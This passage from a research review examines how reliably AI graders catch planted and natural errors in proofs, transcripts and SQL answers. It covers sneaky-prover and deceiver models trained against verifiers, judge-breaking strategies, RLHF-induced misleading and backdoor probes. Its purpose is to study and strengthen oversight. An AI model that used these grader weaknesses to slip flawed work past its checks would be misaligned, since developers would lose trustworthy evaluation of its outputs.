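| 9-billion-parameter model, without | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 27-billion-parameter model, with reference and rubric | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 27-billion-parameter model, without | −0.11 | 0.06 |

The smaller model improved a lot with the reference solution and rubric, but hardly at all without them. The larger model gained slightly more without them, but it had started below chance. Even after training, both models' agreement with the experts was barely better than chance without these materials. The training data also included other corrupted proofs of the same olympiad problems. After Ospanov and colleagues removed those proofs, the smaller model reached only 0.23 with the materials and 0.08 without.

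Much of the improvement came from lower marks. With the materials, the smaller model's average excess fell from 3.23 points to 0.27. It may have learned how severely to apply a rubric without getting much better at finding errors, as Mahdavi and colleagues suspected of their own trained grader. The scores before training were also unusually low, because both models answered without their usual reasoning phase. Elsewhere in the paper, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model scores about 0.31 with the materials, apparently with reasoning switched on.

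The results were more encouraging on a separate set of proofs, which Ma and colleagues had collected from models and experts had graded. The smaller model's kappa rose from 0.70 to 0.79 with the materials and from 0.47 to 0.53 without them, while the larger model's barely changed either way. So the training taught the smaller model something that applies beyond planted errors. But a developer who wants to train a policy on problems without trusted solutions needs a grader that works without a reference, and the trained models still agreed least with the experts in that condition.

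### Wrong numbers and wrong answers

The best source on acceptance rates by type of edit is an audit of a metric called CoT-Pass@k. The older metric Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem reaches the right final answer. CoT-Pass@k also requires a grader to approve the reasoning, so that lucky guesses don't count. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested whether the grader really checks the reasoning, starting with 720 solutions by two small Qwen3.5 models that reached the right final answer. The problems came from competitions and school exams in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and all had a final answer to check.

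A program made four corrupted copies of each solution. Each of three graders then read all five versions three times, and its majority verdict counted. One grader, an 8-billion-parameter model called R1-distill, is the one the metric's inventors used. The table shows how often each grader accepted each version.

| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
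| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle of the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted, right answer kept | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Answer changed everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

After correcting for the clean solutions it rejected, V4-Flash's detection rate was about 81% for wrong final answers, 8% for deletions, and zero for changed numbers. R1-distill accepted most wrong final answers and detected them only slightly more often than the other errors.

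As the last two rows show, V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted more copies when the answer was changed everywhere than when it was changed only at the end. A grader that redid the mathematics should reject at least as many of the copies changed everywhere, since more of the solution is wrong. A wrong answer is apparently easier to notice when it conflicts with the reasoning above it than when the reasoning seems to support it. R1-distill showed the opposite pattern, accepting more of the copies changed only at the end. The size of the change also mattered. When the answer was changed everywhere, Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of the wrong answers that were within 1% of the right value and 26% of those that were more than double it.

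The zero for changed numbers needs some caution, because some of the edits may be harmless. The solutions are transcripts of a model thinking at length, with medians of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens (word fragments) on four of the five problem sets. The program chose the number at random from the middle part of the transcript, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps use it. Deleting the last quarter of a transcript could also be harmless, if that quarter only re-checks an answer the model has already found.

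But harmless edits can't explain the whole result. Even if only one changed number in five actually harmed the proof, a grader that caught those errors would have had an acceptance rate nearly 20 percentage points lower for the edited copies than for the clean ones. For V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, the data rule out a drop of more than about 1.5 points.

The graders reject some solutions that reach the right answer. Qwen3.6 rejected 38% of the correctly answered solutions by older Qwen2.5 models, but only 5% of those by newer models. It was reacting to something in the older models' reasoning, although the audit doesn't establish how many of those rejections were justified. The grader made little difference to the metric for the newer models, where the gap between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 averaged 4.1 points, compared with 19.7 for the older ones.

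These results may not fully apply to proofs. A proof problem states its conclusion in advance, so a corrupted proof usually still ends where it should, and the grader has no wrong answer to notice. The nearest equivalents are the second and third rows of the table, where detection was worst. On the other hand, a finished proof is much shorter than a thinking transcript, and a sensible grader may forgive a stray number in a transcript that it would mark down in a proof. The graders here were also fairly small or cheap models. Stronger ones might do better, though Taşaltı and colleagues cite an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which frontier models rated as flawless up to half of a set of solutions with right answers but invalid reasoning.

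### Corrupted Lean proofs and altered research papers

In Lean there is less doubt about whether an edit broke a proof, because the kernel rejects the corrupted version. Ulusan and colleagues built FormalRewardBench from 250 pairs of correct and incorrect Lean proofs, 50 for each of five strategies for introducing errors. In the setting below, the grader sees each pair twice, once in each order, and must choose the correct proof both times, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The last two columns show models trained specifically as judges.

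| How the incorrect proof came about | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Selene-1-70B | CompassJudger-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small change to a correct proof | 46% | 26% | 44% | 28% |
| Comments defending a failed proof | 52% | 40% | 44% | 34% |
| Python code instead of a Lean proof | 72% | 38% | 96% | 100% |
| New proof with a typical mistake | 50% | 46% | 18% | 12% |
| New proof, long and elaborate, with a flaw | 60% | 36% | 20% | 2% |

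Only the first row contains planted errors in the strict sense. In the other rows a model wrote something incorrect from the start, or added misleading comments to a proof that had already failed. (The paper's text puts most frontier models at 94–100% on the Python pairs, but its own table has them between 38% and 72%.)

Ulusan and colleagues describe the typical mistakes and the long proofs as the hardest, which is true for the judge models but not for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which did worst on the small changes. The differences between rows may be partly noise, since with 50 pairs a score of 46% has a confidence interval of 33% to 60%. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote the errors for all five strategies, so familiarity with them may explain part of its lead over the other models.

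The individual rates probably don't apply to proofs written in prose. A typical small change swaps one hypothesis for another with a similar name, or integers for natural numbers. Lean rejects the result, but a reader of the same argument in prose would often guess what the writer meant. The kernel can also reject a proof for a technical reason even though the mathematical idea is sound.

Two broader patterns seem more likely to hold. First, a grader's success on obvious errors is a poor guide to its success on errors hidden in long proofs. CompassJudger could always tell Python from Lean but almost never found the flaw in a long, elaborate proof. Second, being good at writing proofs did not make a model good at judging them. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model built to write Lean proofs, succeeded on 9% of the pairs, well below chance. It picked the correct proof 95% of the time when that proof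 came first and 10% of the time when it came second, so it was mostly picking whichever proof came first.

None of the five strategies deletes a needed step, so the benchmark can't be used to compare omissions with falsehoods. FLAWS, the test that Xi and colleagues made from machine-learning papers, can't be either, because they asked language models to break a central claim of each paper in whatever way suited it and did not sort the errors by type.

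FLAWS shows how hard it can be to find one error in a long document. The best of five models, GPT 5, located 39.1% of the errors when it could quote up to ten passages, 19.2% counting only its first three and 9.0% counting only its first. Gemini 2.5 Pro located 19.8% with up to ten, but it usually quoted only four passages, whereas GPT 5 quoted nine. These numbers are low partly because Xi and colleagues had filtered out the easy errors, and they come from 2025 models.

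### Missing steps

The clearest evidence about omissions comes from outside mathematics. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took 400 everyday moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, and had a model explain step by step whether the behaviour was acceptable. They then edited the explanations to introduce errors. An omission removed an important premise or step, a contradiction made the explanation conflict with itself, and a hallucination added a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the text. Two annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of cases.

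Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They said yes for 69% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with a hallucination and 39% of those with an omission, but also for 15.5% of the clean explanations. Corrected for these false alarms, the rates are about 63%, 60% and 28%.

Six models showed the same pattern, detecting 70–94% of the contradictions, 50–88% of the hallucinations and 30–68% of the omissions. In a repeated test with five readings of each explanation, the detection rate was 100% for contradictions, 96% for hallucinations and 28% for omissions. More than half of the omissions went unnoticed in all five readings, so a vote among repeated readings would not have caught them.

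Park and colleagues suggest that omissions are harder to notice than contradictions or invented details because there is nothing on the page to point at. They add that readers may assume a missing step was too obvious to mention. Similarly, Naik and colleagues observed that proof graders sometimes fill in a missing argument and credit the author with it.

If that explanation is right, telling the reader what to look for should help more with omissions than with other errors, and it did. Changing the prompt made little difference to the detection of contradictions and hallucinations. For omissions the difference was very large:

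| Prompt | Omissions detected | False alarms on clean explanations | Corrected detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic question about errors | 31% | 20% | 14% |
| Prompt listing the types of error | 79% | 20% | 74% |
| Prompt aimed at omissions | 90% | 50% | 80% |

Most of the improvement in detecting omissions came from the prompt that lists the types of error, and false alarms stayed at 20% with that prompt. They rose only with the last step, to the prompt aimed at omissions. These results are more encouraging than Park and colleagues' conclusion that better detection of omissions brings more false alarms.

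This should be easy to try with proofs. Researchers could add questions to the grading prompt about whether the cases cover every possibility, whether the proof checks the conditions of each theorem it uses, and whether any claim lacks a reason. The unedited controls would show how much the extra questions increase false rejections.

Some omissions should be easier to find in a proof than in a moral explanation. Nobody can list every premise that a moral judgment needs, so readers may reasonably disagree about whether one is missing. A proof by cases has a definite list of cases, which a capable grader can work out from the problem. Other omissions, such as an unstated condition of a familiar theorem, may be just as easy to overlook in a proof.

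### Are omissions harder to find than falsehoods?

The explanations in the moral study support the idea that omissions are harder to find than falsehoods. So does the experience behind *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, where deleting text from psychology papers produced errors that were harder to find than inserted mistakes. The audit of CoT-Pass@k suggests the opposite. Its graders never reacted to a false number in the middle of the reasoning, but they rejected a few more solutions when the last quarter was missing.

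The audit isn't a clean test of the idea, though. The deletion left a visible break before the final answer, so there was still something on the page to find. The false number was one detail among thousands of words, while the moral explanations were far shorter, which made a contradiction in them easier to find.

A better version of the hypothesis may be that graders find an error when it conflicts with something else they are reading, whether the error is a falsehood or an omission. The earlier proof that 6 divides $n^3-n$ has examples of all four combinations:

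| | Something else in the proof conflicts with the edit | Nothing else conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| **False statement** | The sign changes in line 1, but line 3 still uses the factor $n+1$ | The false lemma replaces the true one, and line 5 applies it correctly |
| **Omission** | Line 3 treats two cases and ends "in all three cases" | Line 3 treats two cases and ends "in every case" |

On this view, both errors in the left column should be easier to catch than both errors in the right column. The audit's results for wrong answers fit this for two of the three graders, which rejected a wrong answer more often when the reasoning still pointed to the right one. The results for changed numbers don't fit, because many of these numbers must have conflicted with the steps around them, yet the graders accepted them. Perhaps graders look for errors mainly by comparing the reasoning with the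 conclusion, and check the steps in the middle less carefully. That would also explain why they have difficulty with proofs, where a planted error is nearly always in the middle.

Rubrics should be especially helpful for catching omissions, because a rubric lists what a proof should contain. Trojan-Bench has suitable material for testing this, but no results by error type. One of its examples suggests that the list may be too coarse. The proof never justifies an equivalence on which the whole argument depends, and the experts gave it 1 point. Without a rubric, GPT-5 Mini flagged the missing justification and gave the proof about 3 points on average. With the rubric, it marked the proof complete and gave it 7 points in all 16 attempts. The rubric listed the main steps, and the proof contained something that looked like each of them. Ospanov and colleagues selected this example as one of the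 extreme cases, so it shows that the problem can happen but not how often.

Nobody has yet shown that omissions are harder to detect than false statements in natural-language proofs. The evidence makes it reasonable to guess that they are harder for a grader with a generic prompt, and gives some reason to think that a better prompt would close much of the gap.

A small experiment could test directly whether missing and false justifications are equally hard to catch. The tester could take 100 steps from correct proofs and make two broken versions of each, one with the justification deleted and one with a false justification in its place, then adjust the later lines so that neither version conflicts with them. Suppose a grader caught only the false version in 20 cases, only the omission in 8, and both or neither in the other 72. If the two kinds of error were equally hard to catch, a split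 at least that uneven would have a probability of about 0.04. A hundred well-chosen steps could therefore be enough to reveal a gap of 12 percentage points, but detecting a smaller gap or testing each kind of omission separately would take more.

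## Errors written to deceive a grader

In most of the tests so far, whoever planted the errors chose them without feedback from the grader. In training, the policy learns to write more of the proofs that the grader scores highly. A test is closer to training if the error-writer can also adapt to the grader's scores. Researchers have built several tests and training methods of this kind, though mostly for problems with a final answer.

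### Three degrees of adversary

The weakest adversary is a rule or a person making a predetermined edit. The CoT-Pass@k audit used a program that changed one number in the middle of each solution and would have made the same change for any grader.

A language model asked to make a flaw subtle is a stronger adversary. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) warned the model in its prompt that it would get negative feedback if the flaw was too obvious. But such a model can only guess what a grader will miss. The TROJAN pipeline of Ospanov and colleagues has the same limitation, because only the generating model checks the flaws it plants.

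The strongest adversary has access to the grader's verdicts. It can write many flawed versions and keep the ones that pass, or a training algorithm can reward it for each flaw that gets through. Suppose a grader passes 5% of flawed proofs. An edit chosen in advance gets past it about one time in twenty, but an adversary that tries fifty flaws, each with an independent 5% chance, finds at least one that passes with probability $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%. If the 5% consists of a single kind of flaw that the grader always misses, an adversary that discovers this can use that flaw in every later proof, raising the false acceptance rate from 5% to 100%. Shabadi, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Strategies To Break Judges*, found that error-writers that had learned from a grader's verdicts got more flaws past it than unguided ones.

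Reinforcement learning has the same feedback loop, but predefined edits and prompts that ask for subtle errors do not. A grader can therefore do well against both of those methods and still fail against an author that learns.

### What a deceiver has that a policy lacks

A deceiver that learns from verdicts still differs from a policy trained on the grader's score. The deceiver usually starts with a correct proof, or at least the right answer, and its instructions or reward push it to write a flawed proof. A policy may have no correct proof to start from and may not be trying to mislead anyone. Its reward depends only on the score, so a correct proof works as well as a flawed one that passes.

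A deceiver with a complete proof can put the flaw anywhere, including in a routine step that graders tend to skim. A policy's gap will more often be at the step it could not prove, and the grader may not be able to prove that step either. On easy problems a policy may never need a flaw, whereas a deceiver is rewarded only if it includes one. A deceiver's success rate therefore shows how badly a grader can fail, not how often a policy will make it fail.

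Intent can also affect detection. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It was almost perfect on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a hidden trigger appeared, but no better than chance on misleading outputs that arose from ordinary training. This is only an analogy for proof grading, because the tasks were question answering and programming, and a proof grader reads text rather than activations. Still, it suggests that a detector that works on deliberate errors may not work on accidental ones.

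### How a prover-verifier game works

Researchers can train a grader and a deceiver against each other instead of testing the grader after it is finished. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, took the idea from complexity theory, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but trusted verifier. In their game, the prover always argues for "yes", and the verifier is rewarded for answering correctly. The prover is therefore helpful when the correct answer is yes and deceptive when it is no. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, extended the framework to other protocols, some with several provers.

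The game is meant to produce a verifier that is complete, meaning that some prover can convince it of every true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one. A sound proof grader would have a false acceptance rate of zero against every possible author, which a test with one set of planted errors cannot establish.

Anil and colleagues proved that the outcome of the game depends on the order of play. If the prover commits to a strategy first, it does best by sending messages that reveal nothing about the truth, because the verifier would use any pattern in them. If the verifier sees the problem before choosing its strategy, it can commit to the right answer and ignore the prover. The game has the desired equilibrium when the verifier commits first, without knowing the problem, and the prover then responds as well as it can. Training with a fixed grader follows this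 order, since the policy adapts to a grader that developers have already chosen.

Kirchner and colleagues, at OpenAI, adapted the game to solutions of maths problems and gave it two provers, one helpful and one "sneaky". For a problem $x$, call the helpful prover's solution $h$ and the sneaky prover's solution $s$. Write $v(x,z)$ for the verifier's score of a solution $z$, between 0 and 1, and $c(x,z)$ for its correctness, which is 1 or 0. The rewards are averages over problems:

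$$R_{\text{verifier}} = -\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(v(x,h),\,c(x,h)) + \ell(v(x,s),\,c(x,s))\big]$$

$$R_{\text{helpful}} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(v(x,h),\,c(x,h))\big], \qquad R_{\text{sneaky}} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(v(x,s),\,1-c(x,s))\big]$$

The loss $\ell$ is zero only when the score equals the correctness. The function $r$ must always give a higher value to a solution that fits the prover's role (right for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one) than to one that doesn't. Among solutions that fit, $r$ must increase with the verifier's score.

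In a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, the verifier chooses its strategy knowing that the provers will make their best response, and no player can gain by changing. Kirchner and colleagues proved that the players are in such an equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. The argument for soundness starts from the fact that perfect grading has zero loss, so a verifier in equilibrium must have zero loss too. If it still gave a positive score to some wrong solution, the sneaky prover could get a higher reward by switching to that solution. The prover would then not be making its best response, so the players would not be in equilibrium.

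The proof assumes that the provers can be any function from problems to solutions, so the sneaky prover finds every weakness in the verifier. It also assumes that the verifier can be a perfect grader. Real models satisfy neither assumption. Training can stall while the verifier still has weaknesses that the sneaky prover has failed to find, and Kirchner and colleagues note that they have no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium efficiently.

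### The 2024 experiment

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school word problems, and counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right. The two provers were one model with two prompts. In each round, a fresh copy of the verifier first learned to score right solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the initial prover and from earlier rounds. The provers then trained against that verifier. Their reward depended on the margin by which a solution's score exceeded the average for the same problem and role:

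| Solution | Score above average | Score at or below average |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful prover, right answer | plus the margin | −1 |
| Helpful prover, wrong answer | minus the margin | −1 |
| Sneaky prover, wrong answer | plus the margin | −1 |
| Sneaky prover, right answer | minus the margin | −1 |

The flat penalty breaks the theorem's first condition, because a convincing solution of the wrong kind can earn more than an unconvincing one of the right kind. A reward that met the condition worked worse. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that it let the two provers develop different styles, so the verifier could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones by style alone. Late in that training, a very small classifier could still tell the provers apart, whereas with the reward in the table its accuracy was near chance by the last round. A verifier that relies on style has the same defect as the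 rule that graded proofs by looking for hyphens.

The errors in the sneaky prover's solutions became harder to spot over the rounds. One early solution converts three hours to 150 minutes and then subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. A later one, about painting rooms with a total area of 1,150 square feet, has only one error. It calculates 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its answer is four gallons of paint instead of three.

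The helpful prover became more accurate, and people with 45 seconds per solution could judge its work about as well as the untrained model's. Solutions from a model trained only for right answers became much harder to judge. The game worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a prover of the same size can more easily predict its mistakes. That could be a problem for proof grading, where developers have good reason to use the strongest grader they can afford.

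Proofs would pose another difficulty, because rewarding the sneaky prover requires knowing that its solution is wrong, and most proofs have no answer key. Judging them would require a trusted grader, which is what the game is supposed to produce. Planted errors could avoid this problem if the sneaky prover has to start from a correct proof and make an edit that someone can validate, since the edit would then provide the label.

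### Separating the solver from the explainer

The helpful prover was clearer but less accurate. It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that the 2024 paper calls a legibility tax. In February 2026, Kim and Lee proposed splitting the work into three roles in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. A solver first trains for correct answers and then stays fixed. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's work in a form that is easy to check. A sneaky translator is given the correct answer and writes a convincing solution that reaches a different one.

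The verifier's and the sneaky player's rewards keep the same form. The faithful translator's reward for a translation $t$ is $r(v(x,t), f(t))$, where $f(t)$ is 1 if $t$ keeps the solver's answer and 0 otherwise. Its job is to match the solver even when the solver is wrong, which in effect makes it a second deceiver in those cases. Kim and Lee's theorem states that the players are in a verifier-leading equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts all of that translator's translations with right answers, and the verifier rejects every solution with a wrong answer. The proof closely follows the older one and again assumes that perfect grading is possible and that the translators find their best responses.

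The experiments used small, older models, with Llama-2-7B as the solver and translators and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 as the verifier. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the faithful translator got 56.9%. A reproduction of the older game reached 22.3%.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The faithful translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and tells the translator to end with it, so the translator can keep the solver's accuracy by doing little more than copying that answer. The reproduced prover could not reason before writing its solution, and Kim and Lee acknowledge this may be a main cause of the older game's low accuracy. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

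One of their samples suggests that the game also lets the faithful translator skip steps. The task is to find how many books a library lends in total if it lends 42 one day and three times as many the next. In the last round, the faithful translator works out 42 and 126 and then gives the answer 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator works out the same two numbers but gives the answer 126. Because the working is nearly identical, a verifier can tell the two apart only by doing the missing step itself. A proof grader should object to the missing step, but in this game the faithful translator isn't penalized for it as long as the verifier's score stays high.

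### Do trained verifiers resist new deceivers?

A verifier that beats its training partner may only have learned that partner's habits. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze their verifiers and gave the attackers more resources. In one task, the verifier could see only part of a picture, and the prover told it where to look. The verifier's precision stayed at 1.0 when the prover trained further, and fell only to 0.99 when an optimizer adjusted the messages directly. A verifier trained with a prover that always helped had a precision of zero under both attacks. These were toy tasks with very small networks, so the results mainly show that training against a deceiver can work.

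Kirchner and colleagues attacked their verifiers with three groups of newly trained deceivers. One group was trained with the reward in the table, another with the stricter reward, and the third to maximize the verifier's score. After the initial round, none of them beat a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute stayed exploitable by two of the three attacks until round 4. So the training gave some protection against deceivers with other rewards. But all the attackers came from the same family of models, and a verifier that survives 8,000 steps might fail after more training steps. Kirchner and colleagues call these tests "far from complete".

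They also trained provers that had no assigned role and only the verifier's score as a reward, the closest their study comes to ordinary reinforcement learning. Each round ran until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right, and the next verifier trained on that prover's solutions. Provers generally took longer to exploit later verifiers, but those verifiers were more robust to deceivers only in some cases. Practice against errors that emerge from pursuing a score evidently cannot replace practice against deliberate ones. The first set of attacks, which had better results, is more relevant to a proof grader because its verifiers had practised against deceivers and then faced a prover that only maximized the score.

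Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, tested whether practice against a sneaky generator helps a critic with errors that the generator did not write. The generator turns one correct step of a solution into a wrong one. Another model then completes the solution several times from each version of the step. The edit is valid only if that model reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. The critic then judges the altered step, and the winner gets +1 and the loser −1.

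Two rounds of this training raised the critic's accuracy from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people had marked the errors. But the generator and critic had to be fairly evenly matched. In one version of the second round, the generator fooled the critic only 13.2% of the time, and accuracy fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. The final 77.7% came from pairing the same generator with the older critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time.

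On DeltaBench, which includes long reasoning transcripts, the critic's detection of wrong steps fell from 64.0% to 52.8%, while its acceptance of correct steps rose from 45.9% to 68.2%. With the usual correction for groundless rejections, detection improved from about 22% to 31%, which means the critic had become better at telling wrong steps from correct ones. But it also passed 47% of the wrong steps instead of 36%, so it might have been a worse training reward than before unless someone also made it stricter.

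Checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim can give a guarantee against every deceiver. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements. If a reviewer checks one requirement at random, a bad schedule fails with probability at least 1/100, whatever the prover does. If the reviewer carries out 90% of checks correctly, reducing the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5% takes more than 300 passed checks. A grader could check random steps of a proof in the same way, but the guarantee would require a limit on how often the grader misjudges a flawed step, and a deceiver trains to raise that rate.

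### Telling a deceiver to be strategic

Zhang and colleagues also ran a small stress test on 198 multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA Diamond set, none of which involved proofs. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answer and told it to defend a wrong one. The verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, was not warned of this and could challenge the defence for up to 12 rounds before deciding. In a second condition, they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and to maintain a convincing defence.

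The plain deceiver fooled Haiku on 12 questions (6.1%) and the strategic one on 18 (9.1%). This difference could easily be noise. The reported p-value of 0.307 corresponds to 15 questions on which only the strategic deceiver succeeded, 9 on which only the plain one did, and 3 on which both did. A good chance of detecting a real difference of this size would require roughly a thousand questions. Neither deceiver had trained on Haiku's verdicts, so the low rates are weak evidence of how often a trained one could succeed.

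The same two models had also worked through the questions without being told to deceive. Sonnet's first answer was wrong on 47 of them, and Haiku accepted 7 of those answers (15%) unchanged, a higher rate than for either deceiver. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from 7% to 28%, so this difference too could be due to chance. But on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's honest wrong answers and only 25% of its right ones. Difficulty probably explains much of this. A model trying to be right errs mainly on hard questions, where the verifier is also likely to struggle, while the deceivers also had to defend wrong answers to easy questions.

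## Planted errors compared with errors models make unprompted

The verifier in the test by Zhang and colleagues may have accepted errors that models make unprompted more readily than planted ones. If proof graders do this, their detection rate on planted errors will overstate how often they catch unprompted ones. The direct test is to give one grader both kinds of error and compare the rates. Researchers have seldom done that, and the clearest comparison so far comes from database queries.

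### One checker, two sets of errors

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) audits a system that answers everyday questions about a database. GPT-5.1 writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, then runs it and explains the result. The system scores the answer and withholds it if the score is too low. Some of the checks behind the score are ordinary code, such as one that tests whether every table in the query exists. Others rely on a second model, GPT-5 mini, to judge the answer.

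Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each. Where an error changed the query, they ran the new query and had the model rewrite its explanation to match the result. The code checks caught all 240 errors in their four categories. The model judge caught fewer in its four. The system withheld 90% of the answers about the wrong period, 75% of those with the wrong aggregate (a total instead of an average, say), 75% of those that flipped the question's intent and 70% of the incomplete ones. It withheld 43.7% of the 410 wrong answers that GPT-5.1 had given unprompted.

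These figures understate the gap because the system also withheld 35.7% of the right answers. After the usual correction for rejections of right answers, it detected only about 12% of the natural errors. For planted errors whose detection depended on the model judge, the corrected rate was 55% to 83%, with the unaltered answers as controls. On an easier set of questions, the system withheld 54.8% of the wrong answers and 49.0% of the right ones, for a corrected detection rate of about 11%.

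The two rates are still not fully comparable. Venkat and Anjali planted equal numbers of each type of error the checks were designed to catch, while GPT-5.1's own mistakes need not match those types or proportions. Some of the judge's flags were informative. For example, only 32.5% of the answers it flagged as missing the question's intent were correct. But each informative flag was rare, applying to at most 5.5% of answers.

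The planted errors were also in answers to questions GPT-5.1 could handle, while its natural errors were on questions it got wrong, which were probably harder for the judge too. Part of the score measures how well five independent attempts agree, and a model can misread a question the same way in all five. A planted error changes only one attempt, so it presumably stands out more.

The labels are also uncertain, because another model, GPT-5.4, decided which answers were wrong. When Venkat and Anjali relabelled the answers with a rebuilt version of the labelling prompt, 114 changed from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. These changes don't explain the gap, though. Even if all 114 were right and the system had withheld them as often as other right answers, the corrected detection rate for the remaining errors would rise only to about 17%.

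A database answer has no chain of argument, so the 12% is weak evidence of how many natural errors a proof grader would catch. The direction of the gap is a better guide than its size. Venkat and Anjali conclude that detection rates for planted errors overstate real-world detection, and that anyone who reports a rate for planted errors should also report the rate for real ones.

### Both kinds of error in formal proofs

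*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* comes close to making this comparison for proofs. Its proofs are written in a small logical language that a program can check. One task has 300 proofs, half of them flawed. A theorem prover wrote 38, and random errors were then added to some of these. Four language models wrote the other 262, and any errors in those are the models' own.

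The results table pools the two groups, so it gives no separate detection rates. Separate rates would have been imprecise anyway. If 19 of the 38 had a planted error and a grader caught 17 of those, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from 69% to 97%.

The pooled scores do limit how many natural errors the best models could have missed. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 97% of the proofs correctly, making about nine mistakes. At least 112 of the flawed proofs had natural errors, so even if all nine mistakes were on these proofs, it caught about 92% of them. Natural errors are evidently not hard to catch when the proofs are short (the median is 29 lines) and the rules are explicit.

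A harder version of the task has only planted errors. It consists of 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines, nine of which contain one error each. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 52% and GPT-5.4 on 48%. Most of the wrong verdicts must have been rejections of sound proofs. GPT-5.4, for example, was wrong on 26 proofs and only nine had an error to miss, so it rejected at least 17 of the 41 sound ones. The low scores therefore don't show that the planted errors were harder to find.

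Among the 300 proofs, GPT-5 rejected three for skipping a double-negation step when applying one of De Morgan's laws, but accepted a fourth that skipped the same step. A grader that catches a planted error may therefore miss a natural one of the same form.

### What natural errors look like

A planted error is usually the only flaw, or one of a few, in an otherwise correct proof. When models fail on their own, their proofs are usually further from correct. ProofBench, a dataset from Ma and colleagues, contains 435 expert-graded proofs written by three models for 145 problems from six competitions. Even the strongest model scored 6 or 7 points on fewer than 30% of the problems. The average score was 3.09 on problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, and 1.26 on problems from the US team selection test.

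A grader's false acceptance rate on natural errors depends heavily on how good the flawed proofs are. A proof that deserves 5 points has far fewer flaws for the grader to catch than one that deserves 1, and is much more like a proof with a planted error.

Natural errors can also occur in proofs that reach the right answer. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 experienced olympiad competitors judged 5,062 model-written proofs of 1,010 problems and found 43% of the proofs correct. On problems with a final answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was 8% lower when the proof had to be correct as well as the answer, and o3's was almost 30% lower.

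*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints in full several errors that models made unprompted. One problem asks for all polynomials that turn every repunit (a number such as 111, whose digits are all ones) into another repunit. The proof gives the right family of polynomials but skips the hard half of the problem, which is to show that there are no others. It just asserts that this follows because there are infinitely many repunits. Another proof takes a limit as if a function were continuous, although the problem doesn't guarantee that it is. In a third, the second player is supposed to win a game by setting a trap, but the proof never shows that the player can always set one.

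Some natural errors are made-up results. One problem is about four positive numbers $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$ whose product is 1, and assumes that their sum is greater than $w/x + x/y + y/z + z/w$. The proof cites a "known inequality" which states that, for any four positive numbers with a product of 1, the sum of these ratios is at least the sum of the numbers. That contradicts the problem's assumption, so a grader could reject the proof without knowing any theorems about inequalities. Other errors are much harder to spot. One proof, after about 1,500 words of algebra, tries a single set of numbers, finds that two quantities differ, and concludes that they always differ.

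These errors, such as a missing half, a false lemma or an unchecked condition, look a lot like planted ones. They differ mainly in where they occur. In the repunit and game proofs, the gap is at the step that makes the problem difficult, presumably because the model couldn't do that step. Deleting a sentence at random will usually remove an easier step, but an editor who knows the proof well could target the hard one, which would probably make the test more realistic.

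### Natural errors in known places

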